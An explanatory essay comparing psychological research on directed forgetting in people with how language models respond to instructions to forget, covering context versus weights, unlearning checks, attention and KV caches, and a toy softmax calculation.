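# Telling a language model to forget, compared with training it to unlearn

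## What does it mean to forget on instruction?

In 1969 the psychologists M. T. Turvey and R. P. Wittlinger reported that a cue "not to remember" an item reduced its interference with what people learned next. A cue "not to recall" the item did not significantly reduce the interference.

People now give similar instructions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. For example, a user pastes the wrong address into a conversation and types "forget that, here is the right one". Whether that sentence affects the model as either cue affected people, and whether further training would do more, depend on what counts as forgetting and where the model holds the material.

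### Old material in the way of new

Someone who has just changed a password will often type the old one at the login screen, even though the new one is in memory. Older material makes newer material harder to retrieve correctly, which psychologists call proactive interference. Kliegl and Bäuml (2021), in *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition*, describe a standard laboratory version. Participants learn the pair "house–rent", then "house–lease", and later see "house" and have to give the second partner. They do worse than if the second pair had used a new cue word. The interference depends a good deal on how similar the old and new material are. In a related task, recall declines from trial to trial, and Mercer, in *Familiarity influences on proactive interference in verbal memory*, notes that switching the material, between digits and consonants for example, reduces the decline.

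Forgetting can be useful. Bjork (1970), in *Positive Forgetting*, describes a short-order cook who needs to forget "scramble two, crisp bacon, and an English" once the order is served, because the next one will sound much like it. Bjork and Bjork (1996), in *Continuing Influences of To-Be-Forgotten Information*, add the examples of an old phone number, where the car was parked yesterday and the trump suit of the last hand. In most of these situations, the cue to forget is implicit.

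Directed forgetting is the experimental study of what happens when people are told to forget something they have just studied. The instruction, called the forget cue, may be a word, a change of background colour or a row of minus signs. Experimenters use it in two ways. In the item method, a cue to remember or forget follows each word. Little (2006), in *Directed Forgetting in a Proactive Interference Paradigm*, gives the example of a friend who recites a phone number and immediately adds that it is already in your speed dial, so you hardly try to learn it. In the list method, participants study a whole list, trying to remember it, then learn that they can forget it, then study another. Little compares this to moving house and getting a new phone number after years with the old one. According to Kliegl and Bäuml, people told to forget the first list usually recall it less well, and the second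 list better, than people told to keep remembering both.

### Where a language model holds things

A language model can draw on information in its weights and in its context. The weights are the numbers that training sets, and they hold the knowledge the model can use without being given it in the prompt. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users of its model Claude, calls this "parametric memory" and explains that factual knowledge got there as a side effect of learning to predict text. The context is the text a model receives for the current task, including the conversation so far, any documents the user has attached and any search results. The model can consult this text, but the text does not change the weights. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, compares the context to a "working memory". The lesson for users puts its limit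 for flagship Claude models at a million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

In an ordinary chat, the application sends the model the entire conversation again with each new message, adding the latest message at the end. Bjork contrasted human memory with computer memory, where writing new data to a location destroys what was there. New messages in a chat do not overwrite earlier ones in this way. If a user corrects a phone number and tells the model to forget the wrong one, the correction and the instruction are both added as further text, and the wrong number stays where it was.

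Applications shorten long conversations, usually by having the model write a summary that replaces the original. Material can be lost this way, but nobody chooses which material. In an experiment in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), only 36.8% of the knowledge survived three rounds of summarising.

Given a context *x* and weights *θ*, a language model assigns each possible continuation *y* a probability *p*(*y* | *x*, *θ*). A forget instruction is a sentence in a prompt that tells the model to forget or disregard something, so it lengthens *x* without changing *θ*. Training changes *θ* itself, and the change applies to every later context.

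The weights *θ* stay fixed while a deployed model processes a prompt because producing an answer only requires calculating with them. Changing them is a separate procedure, and developers have practical reasons not to run it after every message. *Memento-Skills* (2026) cites the cost and complexity of continual updates. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that one set of weights serves millions of users with different histories and preferences, so an edit for one customer would affect all of them. Providers therefore update the weights centrally, in cycles of weeks to months according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026).

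*Nested Learning* (2025) compares the resulting condition to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new long-term ones. The model has its training and the current conversation. It loses what it picked up from the conversation when the session ends, as *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) observes, unless the application saves a note from that session and inserts it into the next one.

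Some methods do change the weights in response to use. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) discusses test-time training, which updates part of the weights while the model is answering. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* proposes moving each day's conversations into the weights overnight, which preserved 80.4% of the knowledge in its experiment. If chat products worked that way, a phone number from Monday's conversation would be in the weights by Tuesday, and deleting the conversation would no longer remove the number. The same paper reports that production assistants still overwhelmingly keep the weights frozen for individual users and rely on context.

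Unlearning is further training, or any other change to the weights, that aims to remove chosen material from a model, whether or not it succeeds. Developers divide the relevant data into a forget set, which the method should remove, and a retain set, which it should leave intact. An obvious benchmark is a model trained without the forget set, but building one means training again from the start. One motive for unlearning is privacy, since models can memorise training samples unintentionally and reproduce them under particular prompts, as *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) warns. Another is that facts go out of date. Developers can't simply delete the material in either case, because knowledge in the weights is difficult to update selectively, as *Externalization in LLM Agents* notes.

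### Three ways to check

Suppose a user tells a model that Dana's phone number is 555-0142. Ten messages later, the user says Dana's new number is 555-0187 and asks the model to forget the old one. The model replies that it has. What would show that the model has forgotten the old number?

The simplest check is for disclosure, meaning whether the model still states the material when asked. The user types "What was Dana's old number?" and sees whether the model answers 555-0142.

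A second check is for interference, which means that the material still disturbs answers about something else. The user asks for Dana's current number, or for a party invitation with Dana's contact details at the bottom, without mentioning the old number. If the invitation contains 555-0142, or a blend of the two numbers such as 555-0182, the old number is still interfering.

Recoverability, the most probing of the three, is whether another kind of test or a little retraining can bring the material back. The user might offer four numbers and ask which of them appeared earlier, or ask for a French translation of the whole conversation. If the old number was instead in the training data and a developer has tried to make the model unlearn it, a tester can also run a relearning test, which involves briefly retraining the model on the removed numbers and comparing how quickly it learns them with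 how quickly it learns numbers it has never seen. If it learns the removed numbers faster, it had retained some trace of them.

A model can easily pass one of these checks and fail another. It might decline to give Dana's old number and then print it on the invitation, which passes on disclosure and fails on interference. Another model might use the new number every time but recite the old one on request. That is enough for a user who only wants the invitation to be right, but it doesn't help Dana, who changed numbers to get away from someone.

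The same thing happens in people. Bjork showed 48 participants lists of paired syllables and words, with a change of background colour as the cue to forget everything before it. The pairs they were told to forget did not impair recall of later ones. Average recall was 73% with no earlier pairs and between 75% and 77% with one, two or three. At the end of the session, he tested some of the earlier pairs anyway. When one such pair had been followed by one new pair, 30 of the 48 participants still produced the right word. On two longer lists, only five and four did. The instruction to forget therefore prevented interference but, at least on the short list, did not prevent disclosure.

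An instruction to forget can also reduce interference from words while leaving them recoverable. In *Effects of Instructions to Forget in Short-Term Memory* (Block, 1971), participants recalled 40.7% of the second six words in a sequence when they also had to remember the first six, and 58.3% when a cue told them to forget the first six. Recall was 60.3% without the first six words, so the cue removed nearly all of the interference. Participants then took a surprise recognition test on the earlier words, scored with *d′*, which measures how well people tell old words from new, where zero is guessing. The score was 0.60 for the words they had been told to forget and 0.63 for the others, practically the same.

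Bjork and Bjork gather further evidence that little had been lost. People relearn the forgotten items as readily as items they were supposed to remember. Interference from the forgotten items can also return. In their experiments, participants studied 16 words, received a forget cue and studied 16 more. When four of the forgotten words then appeared as wrong options on a recognition test, recall of the new words fell to about the level it had without a forget cue. A recognition test without any forgotten words did not have this effect. The absence of interference can therefore be temporary, and detecting this requires a different kind of test.

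The closest language-model equivalent of these experiments measures only interference. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to the same items, much like successive blood-pressure readings for one patient, and asked for the latest value of each. As older values accumulated, the models more often gave one of them instead of the latest, and telling the models to forget them helped only marginally. Because the test never asked for an old value, it doesn't show what a model would do if asked directly for one it had been told to keep to itself.

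Recoverability also means something different for a forget instruction than for unlearning. As long as the old number is in the context, it is trivially recoverable, because the application could print it even if the model never did, however the instruction is worded. The open questions about a forget instruction are whether the model will state the number and whether the number will affect its other answers. With unlearning, the hard part is determining whether the text is recoverable, because a model that has only stopped producing it may give the same answers as one that no longer holds it.

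### Where the comparison with people runs out

The people in these experiments were asked to forget things they had learned seconds or minutes before. Bjork showed each pair for three seconds, and Block showed each word for 0.6 seconds. Such short intervals are typical of the field. *Neural mechanisms of motivated forgetting* (Anderson and Hanslmayr, 2014) describes directed forgetting as cueing participants to forget information they have just acquired. Such information is much more like text in a language model's context than knowledge in its weights.

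One of the words Bjork and Bjork used was "dolphin". A participant who followed the forget cue had some trouble recalling that "dolphin" was on the list, but the experiment did not try to make anyone forget what a dolphin is. A developer wants roughly that second kind of forgetting from unlearning, since the target is something the model absorbed in training and may have connected with a great deal else. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since Anderson and Hanslmayr mention directed forgetting of autobiographical memories, which can be much older than a word list. But these are still memories of episodes in a person's life, not general knowledge.

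Even for information in the context, the likeness to human forgetting is only partial. Bjork thought that people used the forget cue to mentally separate the remaining items from the forgotten ones and to rehearse only the items that still counted. A list fades from memory when nobody rehearses it, but Dana's old number stays complete in the conversation log until the application removes it. If a model did respond to "forget that" as people respond to a forget cue, it would do so with the old number still in its context.

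## What did forget cues do in human memory?

Turvey and Wittlinger studied short-term memory, the ability to hold a small amount of material for a few seconds. Psychologists in the 1960s commonly measured it with the Brown–Peterson task, which John Brown and Lloyd and Margaret Peterson introduced in the late 1950s.

### The Brown–Peterson task

A participant sees three consonants, such as "KXB", counts backwards in threes for several seconds to prevent rehearsal, and then tries to recall them. Bennett (1971), in *Theoretical Implications of Proactive Interference in Short-Term Memory*, compares this to holding one partial result in mental arithmetic while working out the next. Stonebraker (1980), in *The Effects of Cue Delay on Directed Forgetting in the Pigeon*, reports that the Petersons' participants recalled only about 10% of the items after 18 seconds. Simple fading would produce a curve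 roughly like this. If an item has a constant probability *f* of disappearing each second, the probability of recalling it after *t* seconds is (1 − *f*)^*t*, and an *f* of 0.12 gives 10% after 18 seconds.

But time alone causes little forgetting. Bennett describes experiments by Keppel and Underwood in which people recalled their first item about as well after 18 seconds as after three. The delay mattered increasingly on later trials, so most of the loss came from proactive interference. People's mistakes also suggest interference. When they wrongly give an item from an earlier trial, it usually comes from one of the last few trials and almost never from more than about nine trials back. In Bennett's own experiment, participants chose between a word from the current item and another word. They made more mistakes when the other word came from a recent trial, which suggests that they had trouble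 telling which of two familiar words was the current one.

As Bjork pointed out, the Brown–Peterson task already contains an implicit forget cue, because nobody needs an item once its trial is over. That cue ought to reduce the interference, but the interference builds up anyway. Coccia and Wickens (1976), in *The effect of instructions to forget on proactive inhibition*, made the cue explicit. Before the test began, they told one group to forget each item after recalling it and gave another group no such instruction. The two groups recalled about the same number of items. Coccia and Wickens suggested that people cannot actively erase a memory. Another possible reason is that the instruction was redundant, since the control group could also see that they had finished with each item and had probably stopped trying to remember it too.

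### "Not to remember" and "not to recall"

Turvey and Wittlinger's experiment was one of a burst of studies from around 1970 that used forget cues to find out why interference occurs, and Woodward and Bjork (1971) list it among them. Secondary accounts report that only the not-to-remember cue had a significant effect, but they leave out the full wording of the cues, when each one appeared, and the recall scores. It is therefore hard to judge how large the benefit was, or whether the cues differed in anything besides their wording.

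The contrast is also weaker than it looks. Suppose one cue raised recall by 12 percentage points and the other by 8, and an effect had to reach 10 points to be statistically significant. Only the first cue's effect would be significant, although the two effects were similar in size. Only a direct comparison between the cues could show that one worked better.

If the difference is real, the wording may explain it. Someone told "You needn't remember this number" can stop keeping the number in mind, but a cautious participant told "You needn't recall this number" might go on rehearsing it, because the cue only means that nobody will ask for it. This reading would fit the rehearsal explanation that, according to Block, Turvey and Wittlinger tended to favour. But a difference in timing could produce the same pattern. If people received one cue before they studied the new item and the other afterwards,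 the later cue might have failed because it came too late. Whether or not that happened in 1969, other experiments from the same years show how much the timing of a forget cue matters.

### Before the new material or after it

Bjork's forget cue was a change of background colour, which might have prevented interference just by dividing the list into two visible parts. To test this, he showed the same slides to 24 other people and told them the colours meant nothing. Their recall of the later pairs was 84% with no earlier pairs, and fell to 78%, 75% and 72% with one, two and three. On lists of the same lengths, the people who treated the colour change as a forget cue scored 78% with no earlier pairs and between 80% and 83% with one to three.

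The mistakes differed as well. When the colours meant nothing, 21% of the errors on lists with earlier pairs were answers from those pairs. With the forget cue, only 4% were, almost as if the list had started at the colour change.

In a further experiment, Bjork varied when the forget cue came. Each of 36 participants saw two pairs on a yellow background, then an instruction, then two pairs on green, then a second instruction, and finally a test of one pair. On some lists, the first instruction told them to forget the yellow pairs. On others, they were not told until the second instruction, after they had seen all four pairs.

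When participants were told before studying the green pairs that they could forget the yellow ones, they got 89% of the green pairs right. When they were told after studying the green pairs, they got 62% right, hardly better than the 57% they got when they had to remember everything. With the late cue, about half of their errors were answers from the yellow pairs. With the early cue, they gave such an answer once in 288 tests.

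Block found that timing mattered similarly for trigrams, which are groups of three consonants. His 24 participants read aloud a stream of digits, one per second, and named each digit's colour, which left them little chance to rehearse. Two trigrams appeared in the stream, and at the end a cue indicated which one to recall. On some trials, dashed lines shortly after a trigram were the signal to forget it. Block also varied whether the two trigrams sounded alike, as B, C and D do with G, P and T.

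| What participants had to recall | Trigrams sounded alike | Trigrams sounded different |
|---|---|---|
| Second trigram, no forget cue | 58.4% | 79.5% |
| Second trigram, after a cue to forget the first | 74.6% | 87.9% |
| First trigram, no forget cue | 44.1% | 49.0% |
| First trigram, after a cue to forget the second | 45.1% | 46.2% |

Participants who saw only the second trigram recalled it 84.4% of the time. The forget cue therefore removed all the measurable interference from the first trigram when the two sounded different, and about three-fifths of it when they sounded alike. Participants who received the cue also mistakenly gave letters from the first trigram about half as often.

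The bottom half of the table covers the reverse problem, retroactive interference, in which newer material disrupts memory of older material. Participants who saw only the first trigram recalled it 75.7% of the time. Those who also saw a second recalled the first much less often, and telling them afterwards that they could forget the second did not improve their recall of the first. In Bjork's experiment, however, permission to forget the green pairs raised recall of the yellow ones from 54% to 65%. Block notes that Reed found a similar gain in one experiment but not in the next.

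A forget cue thus helped most when people received it before studying the material they had to keep. Timing could therefore also explain Turvey and Wittlinger's result, but these later experiments give no reason to prefer that explanation to the difference in wording.

### Erasing, rehearsing and sorting

Block considered three things people might do when they receive a forget cue: erase the old items, stop rehearsing them and concentrate on the new ones, or sort the old and new items into separate groups.

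People do not erase items when told to forget them, since a late cue does not work as well as an early one and people still produce some forgotten items on surprise tests. On the shortest of Bjork's surprise tests, 30 of the 48 participants still produced the forgotten word. Everyone in the control experiment got the first pair right on a list of that length, so the cue reduced what people could produce but did not erase it. On a list with two forgotten pairs and three new ones, five of the 48 were right, or 10%, compared with 38% in the control experiment.

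Bjork and Woodward (1973) warn, however, that an unexpected request for forgotten items may disrupt people's attempts to recall anything. They cite an experiment by Bruce and Papay in which participants suddenly had to recall every word in a list, including the ones they had been free to forget. Even their recall of the last few words, normally the easiest, suffered. The last list of a session may also differ from the others, since people have had practice by then and have built up interference. The disruption would make forgotten items look weaker than they are, so it doesn't support the view that they were erased, but it does make five out of 48 a poor estimate of how much was left.

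In an experiment that Bjork describes, Reitman, Tanner and Bjork avoided the surprise by warning participants that they would occasionally be tested on a pair they had been told to forget. They marked these tests with asterisks and asked participants to go on forgetting regardless. Afterwards they interviewed everyone and excluded anyone who admitted to not always trying to forget. That removed 50 of the 82 people, a large share to exclude on the basis of an interview. Among those who remained, the forgotten pairs did not interfere with the new ones at all, yet people recalled them far more often than chance would predict. When they got a forgotten pair wrong, they often gave the answer from another forgotten pair.

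Selective rehearsal is a more promising explanation. A person who learns that the yellow pairs no longer matter can spend the next few seconds rehearsing the green ones. This explains why cues do so little when they come too late for that rehearsal. Roediger and Crowder, in *Instructed forgetting*, tested the explanation with a Brown–Peterson task. The background colour signalled whether participants should remember and rehearse a trigram, remember it without rehearsing, or forget it. Participants counted backwards at their own pace, and their counting speed measured how much they were secretly rehearsing. They rehearsed less when cued to forget, which accounted for some of their poor recall but not all of it.

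Pigeons seem to do something similar. Stonebraker trained pigeons to compare a colour with one they had seen a few seconds earlier. A signal during the gap indicated whether the comparison would take place. When the comparison took place despite a signal that it would not, the birds did worse the earlier the signal had come. When the signal indicated that the comparison would take place, its timing made no difference. Apparently the pigeons had been actively keeping the colour in mind and stopped when they no longer had a reason to.

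Other experiments suggest that rehearsal comes in more than one form. Stonebraker describes a study in which people waited up to 12 seconds between seeing a word and learning whether to remember it. Longer waits improved their final recognition of the word but not their recall. The researchers proposed that participants had merely repeated the word to themselves during the wait, because they had no reason to build associations around a word they might soon discard. Wetzel later argued that participants had also used the longer waits to review words they already knew they had to remember, which confounded the comparison. When Wetzel kept the wait constant within each list, longer waits improved recall as well.

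Rehearsal cannot fully explain why the cue worked for Block's participants. It worked even though they were busy naming digits and, in his second experiment, had to read a word aloud every 0.6 seconds. If they had rehearsed the remaining words at the expense of the words they were told to forget, they should have recognised fewer of the latter later, but they recognised just as many. Block therefore preferred the idea that people keep the old and new words in separate groups and search only the relevant group at the test.

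Sorting alone does not easily explain the timing results. The yellow and green pairs in Bjork's experiment already formed two obvious groups, so a participant who received the forget cue late could in principle have ignored the yellow group just as easily. Bjork therefore combined sorting with rehearsal. The two reinforce each other, since rehearsing the green pairs together helps make them a group. The psychologist William Epstein and his colleagues thought that a selective search during recall was enough without rehearsal. In 1980, Stonebraker judged that most of the evidence was against this view.

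An experiment by Bjork and Geiselman (1978) suggests how the sorting might take place. When participants could use the cues as they liked, they were later very good at distinguishing the words they had to keep from the words they could forget. They did worse when the experimenters made them retrieve both kinds of words during the list. It seems that people normally retrieve only the words they have to keep, and that this later helps them recognize which words those were. People who have to bring to mind a word they were told to forget, even to set it aside, lose some of that advantage.

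### Why recognition suffers in some experiments

For a time, the literature contained conflicting results on whether people recognise words they were told they could forget as often as other words. Block found that they did. In two experiments reported in *Long-Term Recognition and Recall Following Directed Forgetting*, MacLeod found that people recognised the items they could forget less often than the items they had to remember. The gap was as large one and two weeks later as it had been at the start.

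In 1993, Basden, Basden and Gargano found that telling people to forget words impaired recognition of those words when a cue followed each word (the item method), but not when a single cue followed a whole list (the list method). Researchers had been using the two methods more or less interchangeably, as *The item and list methods of directed forgetting* (MacLeod, 1999) explains. With the item method, participants recognised 92% of the words they were told to remember and 77% of the words they were told to forget. With the list method, the figures were 90% and 89%.

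Given those scores, the test might have been too easy to reveal a difference on the list method. MacLeod repeated the comparison with 48 students and a harder test, and the gap between the methods was even clearer.

| Method and instruction | Recalled | Recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Item method, words to remember | 28.0% | 81.4% |
| Item method, words to forget | 5.6% | 51.7% |
| List method, words to remember | 31.1% | 80.8% |
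| List method, words to forget | 16.8% | 79.3% |

The likely reason is how much effort people have already put into learning a word when the cue arrives. In the item method, they see a word for a second and can wait for the cue before trying to learn it. If the cue is to forget, they never properly learn the word, so it is hard to recall and hard to recognise later. In the list method, the cue comes after they have studied two dozen words in earnest, so the words are already in memory.

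Even with the item method, participants kept some memory of the words they had been free to forget. They said "old" to 51.7% of those words, compared with only 16.2% of words that had never appeared. The explanation also fits Block's second experiment, since his participants read six words before they saw any cue.

For the list-method scores in the table, every participant was told to forget the first half of the list and remember the second half, as is standard for the method. The difference in recall between 31.1% and 16.8% may therefore partly reflect how long ago people saw the words. Comparisons with people told to keep remembering both halves avoid this problem and also show a drop in recall.

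A forget cue lowers recall of words that people can still recognise. For many years, the most popular explanation was retrieval inhibition, the idea that the cue leads people to suppress their access to the earlier words without weakening the memory of them. Geiselman, Bjork and Fishman (1983) supplied some of the best evidence for it. They gave people some words to learn and others that they met only in passing, and the forget cue lowered recall of both. Nobody had been trying to learn the incidental words, so a decision to stop rehearsing could hardly explain their lower recall.

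Inhibition would also explain why seeing a forgotten word again can undo the effect of the cue. Basden, Basden and Gargano gave participants a recall test after the recognition test. With the list method, people now recalled 57% of both the words they had been cued to forget and the words they had been cued to remember. With the item method, the gap remained, at 15% and 64%. The list-method result fits Bjork and Bjork's finding that interference from a forgotten list returns once a few of its words have appeared on a test.

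A second explanation is a change in mental context rather than suppression. People remember best when their state of mind at the test resembles their state of mind when they learned the material. When they hear that a list no longer matters, they may start thinking about something else, and so study the next list in a different mental context. That context lasts until the test, which makes the second list easier to recall and the first harder. Bäuml and Kliegl (2013) point out that deliberately changing context between two lists reduces proactive interference, just as a forget cue does. Testing people on the first list before they study the second also reduces it. A forget cue may therefore be one of several ways to separate old material from new, with no special effect on the old material itself.

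Context change and selective rehearsal are hard to tell apart, because both allow the words to stay in memory and a reminder to bring them back. One way to separate them is to ask people to forget only some of the words on the first list. A change of mental context should make all of those words harder to recall, including the ones people still need, because they learned them all in the same state of mind. People who were only choosing what to rehearse could keep rehearsing the words they needed.

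Another proposed explanation for why people learn the second list better is that a forget cue resets encoding, the process of getting new material into memory. Attention flags as a list goes on, and people usually remember the first words best. If a forget cue makes the second list feel like a fresh start, its first few words should regain that advantage. Block's results from 1971 fit this well, although he interpreted them differently. The cue helped mainly with the first few words after it, which participants remembered almost as well as if there had been no earlier list. A reset of this kind would explain better memory for the new material without inhibition, a change of context at the test, or any change in memory for the old material.

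### Forgetting or keeping quiet?

All of these explanations assume that people could not recall the words they failed to produce, but participants may simply have been cooperating with the experimenter. Someone who has been told to forget certain words may not search very hard when the same experimenter later asks for them, or may think of a word and not write it down. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues, such as the instruction to forget, that suggest what behaviour the experimenter wants. As early as 1968, a researcher quoted by MacLeod called this withholding "perhaps the most serious experimental" problem in the field.

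Earlier attempts to rule it out had shortcomings. Woodward and Bjork offered money just before the recall test, but the sums were small and the same for every word. In 1985, Geiselman and three colleagues awarded nine points for one kind of word and one point for the other, and the difference in recall stayed the same whichever kind was worth more. But the points had no evident purpose, and participants may not have cared about them.

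MacLeod used money to test whether people were withholding words they had been told to forget. After they had studied 48 words, half of which they were told to forget, he asked them to write down every word they could, and encouraged them to try just as hard for the forget words as for the others. He then collected the sheets and announced a second test that paid 50 cents for each additional forget word, so someone who had withheld all 24 could earn $12.

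Participants earned almost nothing. Of the words they had been told to forget and had missed the first time, they recalled 1.8% with the item method and 3.0% with the list method, or roughly half a word per person. They recovered slightly more of these words than of the words they had been told to remember, which would fit a very small amount of withholding. But the difference was not statistically significant, and they were paid only for the words they had been told to forget.

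Basden and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 1994 by comparing a forget cue with a hypnotist's suggestion to forget. For a second recognition test, they told participants they could now remember. People who had received the suggestion under hypnosis recognised more words than before, as if they had been holding back, but those who had received a forget cue did not improve.

The people in MacLeod's experiment who could not recall the words even when offered money then took the recognition test, and those who had used the list method recognized 79% of the words. When he showed them the same words again and asked whether they had been told to remember or forget each one, they were right 52.5% of the time, no better than chance. They knew they had seen the words but had largely lost track of which ones they were meant to forget, although confusion was likely by then because this test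 came after three others on the same words.

Forget cues therefore removed little or nothing that people had already learned, even when they eliminated all measurable interference. The item method came closest to leaving people with no memory of a word, because the cue arrived early enough to stop them from learning it properly.

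## Can an instruction change text that a model has already read?

Bjork's participants benefited little from a forget cue that came after they had studied the new pairs. Timing also matters for language models, but for a more mechanical reason. In the standard design, an instruction cannot change the model's stored record of earlier text, only how the model uses that record afterwards.

### Attention, step by step

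A language model turns each token in its context into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that update them. Within a layer, attention is the only operation that moves information from one token to another. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) gives the example "Harvey played with Jonny on the swings before he went home". Updating the vector for "he" requires information from "Harvey", so "Harvey" should get a large share of the attention.

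From each token's vector, a layer computes three more, called the query, the key and the value. If the context were a filing cabinet, the query would be what someone is looking for, the key would be the label on a folder and the value would be the papers inside. To update the token at position *t*, the layer takes that token's query *q* and scores it against the key *k*ⱼ of every position *j* up to *t*:

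*s*ⱼ = *q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*

The dot product *q* · *k*ⱼ is larger the better the query and key match. Dividing by √*d*, where *d* is the length of the vectors, keeps long vectors from producing extreme scores. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1:

*a*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₜ)]

Finally, the layer adds the values in these proportions, *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₜ*v*ₜ, and uses the sum to update the token. It does all this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values.

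The sums stop at position *t* because of the causal mask, a rule that hides later tokens. Models learn by predicting the next word, and *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) explains that this task would be trivial if the next word were visible. Models built with this mask are called decoder-only, and most chatbots use them.

### What a later instruction can reach

Suppose a conversation contains Dana's old number, 555-0142, and ends with "Forget Dana's old number". In the first layer, the model computes keys and values for the old number from its tokens and their positions. The causal mask lets those tokens attend only to the number itself and earlier text, so the keys and values computed from the result in the second layer also depend only on that text. The same is true of every later layer. The keys and values for the old number would therefore be the same if the user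 had typed something else, or nothing, at the end.

Software normally takes advantage of this by storing the keys and values a model has computed in what *Learning to Forget* (2026) and other papers call a KV cache, and adding to the cache as the text grows. If an application resends the conversation and the model starts from scratch, the model computes the same keys and values, because the text is still in the same order.

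The old number contributes to the answer through the sum of *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ over its tokens. A later instruction cannot change *v*ⱼ, so it has to work by changing *a*ⱼ. In *Lend Me Your Eyes*, Luo and Chatziafratis (2026) measured how much *a*ⱼ changes when different questions follow the same text, such as questions about a news article's topic and its location. In all six models, attention to the text when answering was nearly the same for both questions through the first half of the layers. The difference in attention grew between 40% and 70% of the way through the layers. It was much smaller in versions of the models that had not been trained to follow instructions, so the ability to attend to earlier text differently depending on a later request seems to come largely from that training. They did not ask any model to forget anything.

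An instruction also adds its own keys and values. While the model processes "Forget Dana's old number", it can draw on the number, and the instruction's vectors may then encode that 555-0142 is out of date. When the model processes later tokens, it can use that information alongside the original entry, which remains unchanged.

An instruction can do more if it comes before the text it refers to. If a prompt begins "The first number below is out of date", the model can use that sentence while it processes the number, so the number's keys and values may differ from the start. Many real corrections, such as "forget that, here is the right one", come after the old number but before the new one.

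| Position of the instruction | Stored keys and values of the old number | Stored keys and values of the new number | Use of both numbers in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before both numbers | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Between them | Cannot change | Can change | Can change |
| After both numbers | Cannot change | Cannot change | Can change |

A language model's design allows it to represent a number differently after reading that the number is out of date. Whether a particular model does so depends on what it learned in training.

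Some experimental designs give later tokens more power over earlier ones. Liu (2026), in *First Passage Attention*, uses the example of someone who types "c", "a", "t", presses backspace and types "r". The standard attention formula has no separate term that lets the backspace lower the score of "t". An earlier design, the Forgetting Transformer, has such a term, but it also lowers the scores of everything older than "t", including the "c" and "a" that should remain. Liu's design lets a later token suppress a recent one while sparing older ones, and a fully suppressed token cannot recover. Liu tested it in a language model with 110 million parameters, far smaller than the models in chat products.

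### Storage and retrieval

An instruction placed after the text can affect only what psychologists call retrieval, whatever its wording. A user could give a model a number and then type a version of either of Turvey and Wittlinger's cues, "you needn't remember this number" or "you needn't recall this number". Neither sentence could change the keys and values already stored for the number. If one worked better than the other, it would be because of how the model had learned to respond to those words.

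An instruction placed before the text is more like the cue in the item method, except that a model cannot avoid storing the words it is told to ignore. It computes and stores keys and values for every token.

A model also has nothing like rehearsal for a late cue to interrupt, because its keys and values do not fade with time or grow stronger with use. In all 39 models tested in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), older material disrupted memory for newer material more than the reverse, whereas people learning word pairs typically show the opposite. Similar-looking errors in people and models may therefore have different causes.

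### A toy calculation

An invented example shows how much an instruction might achieve through attention alone. Suppose Dana has changed phone numbers several times, and a single attention head has to find the current one. The current number scores 3 points higher than each outdated number, and nothing else in the context gets any attention.

Each extra point multiplies a number's share relative to the others by *e*, or about 2.72. With a gap of *g* points and *n* outdated numbers, the current number's share is

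*e*^*g* / (*e*^*g* + *n*)

For a gap of 3, *e*^*g* is about 20. With four outdated numbers, the current one gets 20 / 24, or 83%, of the attention. With 99, it gets 20 / 119, or 17%, although its own score has not changed. If a forget instruction then lowers the score of every outdated number by 2 points, the gap widens to 5 and the current number's share rises from 17% to 60%.

| Outdated numbers | Share with a gap of 3 | Share with a gap of 5 | Gap needed for a 50% share |
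|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 97% | 1.4 |
| 99 | 17% | 60% | 4.6 |
| 999 | 2% | 13% | 6.9 |

For the current number to keep half the attention, *e*^*g* must equal *n*, so *g* = ln *n*. The required gap therefore grows slowly, by about 2.3 points for every tenfold increase in outdated entries. But a forget instruction that widens the gap by a fixed amount will still fail eventually if old entries keep accumulating. Softmax never gives any entry a share of exactly zero, so an instruction that works by lowering scores can make an old number's share tiny but can't eliminate it.

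*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) both derive the same logarithm more generally, for relevant tokens among a growing number of irrelevant ones. One remedy, which *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) applies to very long contexts, is to multiply all the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the context's length, so that the gaps between them widen as the text gets longer. A user cannot do this from the prompt, because it requires changing the model.

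An instruction to forget also gets diluted as the context grows. If attention were spread evenly, a ten-token instruction would get 10% of it in a context of 100 tokens and 1% in a context of 1,000. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) uses this dilution to explain why models drift away from their instructions in long conversations. "Forget the old number" may therefore have less effect fifty messages later than it had at first.

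Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, found this kind of competition in real models. They gave models dialogues in which a user's preferences changed and asked for the latest one. When Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, wrongly gave an old preference, the old preferences' share of the attention, relative to the current one's, was 19.4 percentage points higher than when it answered correctly. The model had failed to retrieve the current preference but had not lost it. On these wrong answers, a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a model's internal activations, gave the current preference an average probability of 84.8%.

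They then changed the attention scores directly, raising those of the current preference and lowering those of the old ones, as the toy instruction does, without changing the model's weights. Accuracy rose from 42% to 89% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 5% to 81% in Mistral-7B. Restating the current preference before the question brought Llama to 65% and Mistral to 98%, so changing the scores was not always better than changing the prompt. In both cases, a separate program had already identified the current preference, which a model told only to "forget the old one" has to do itself.

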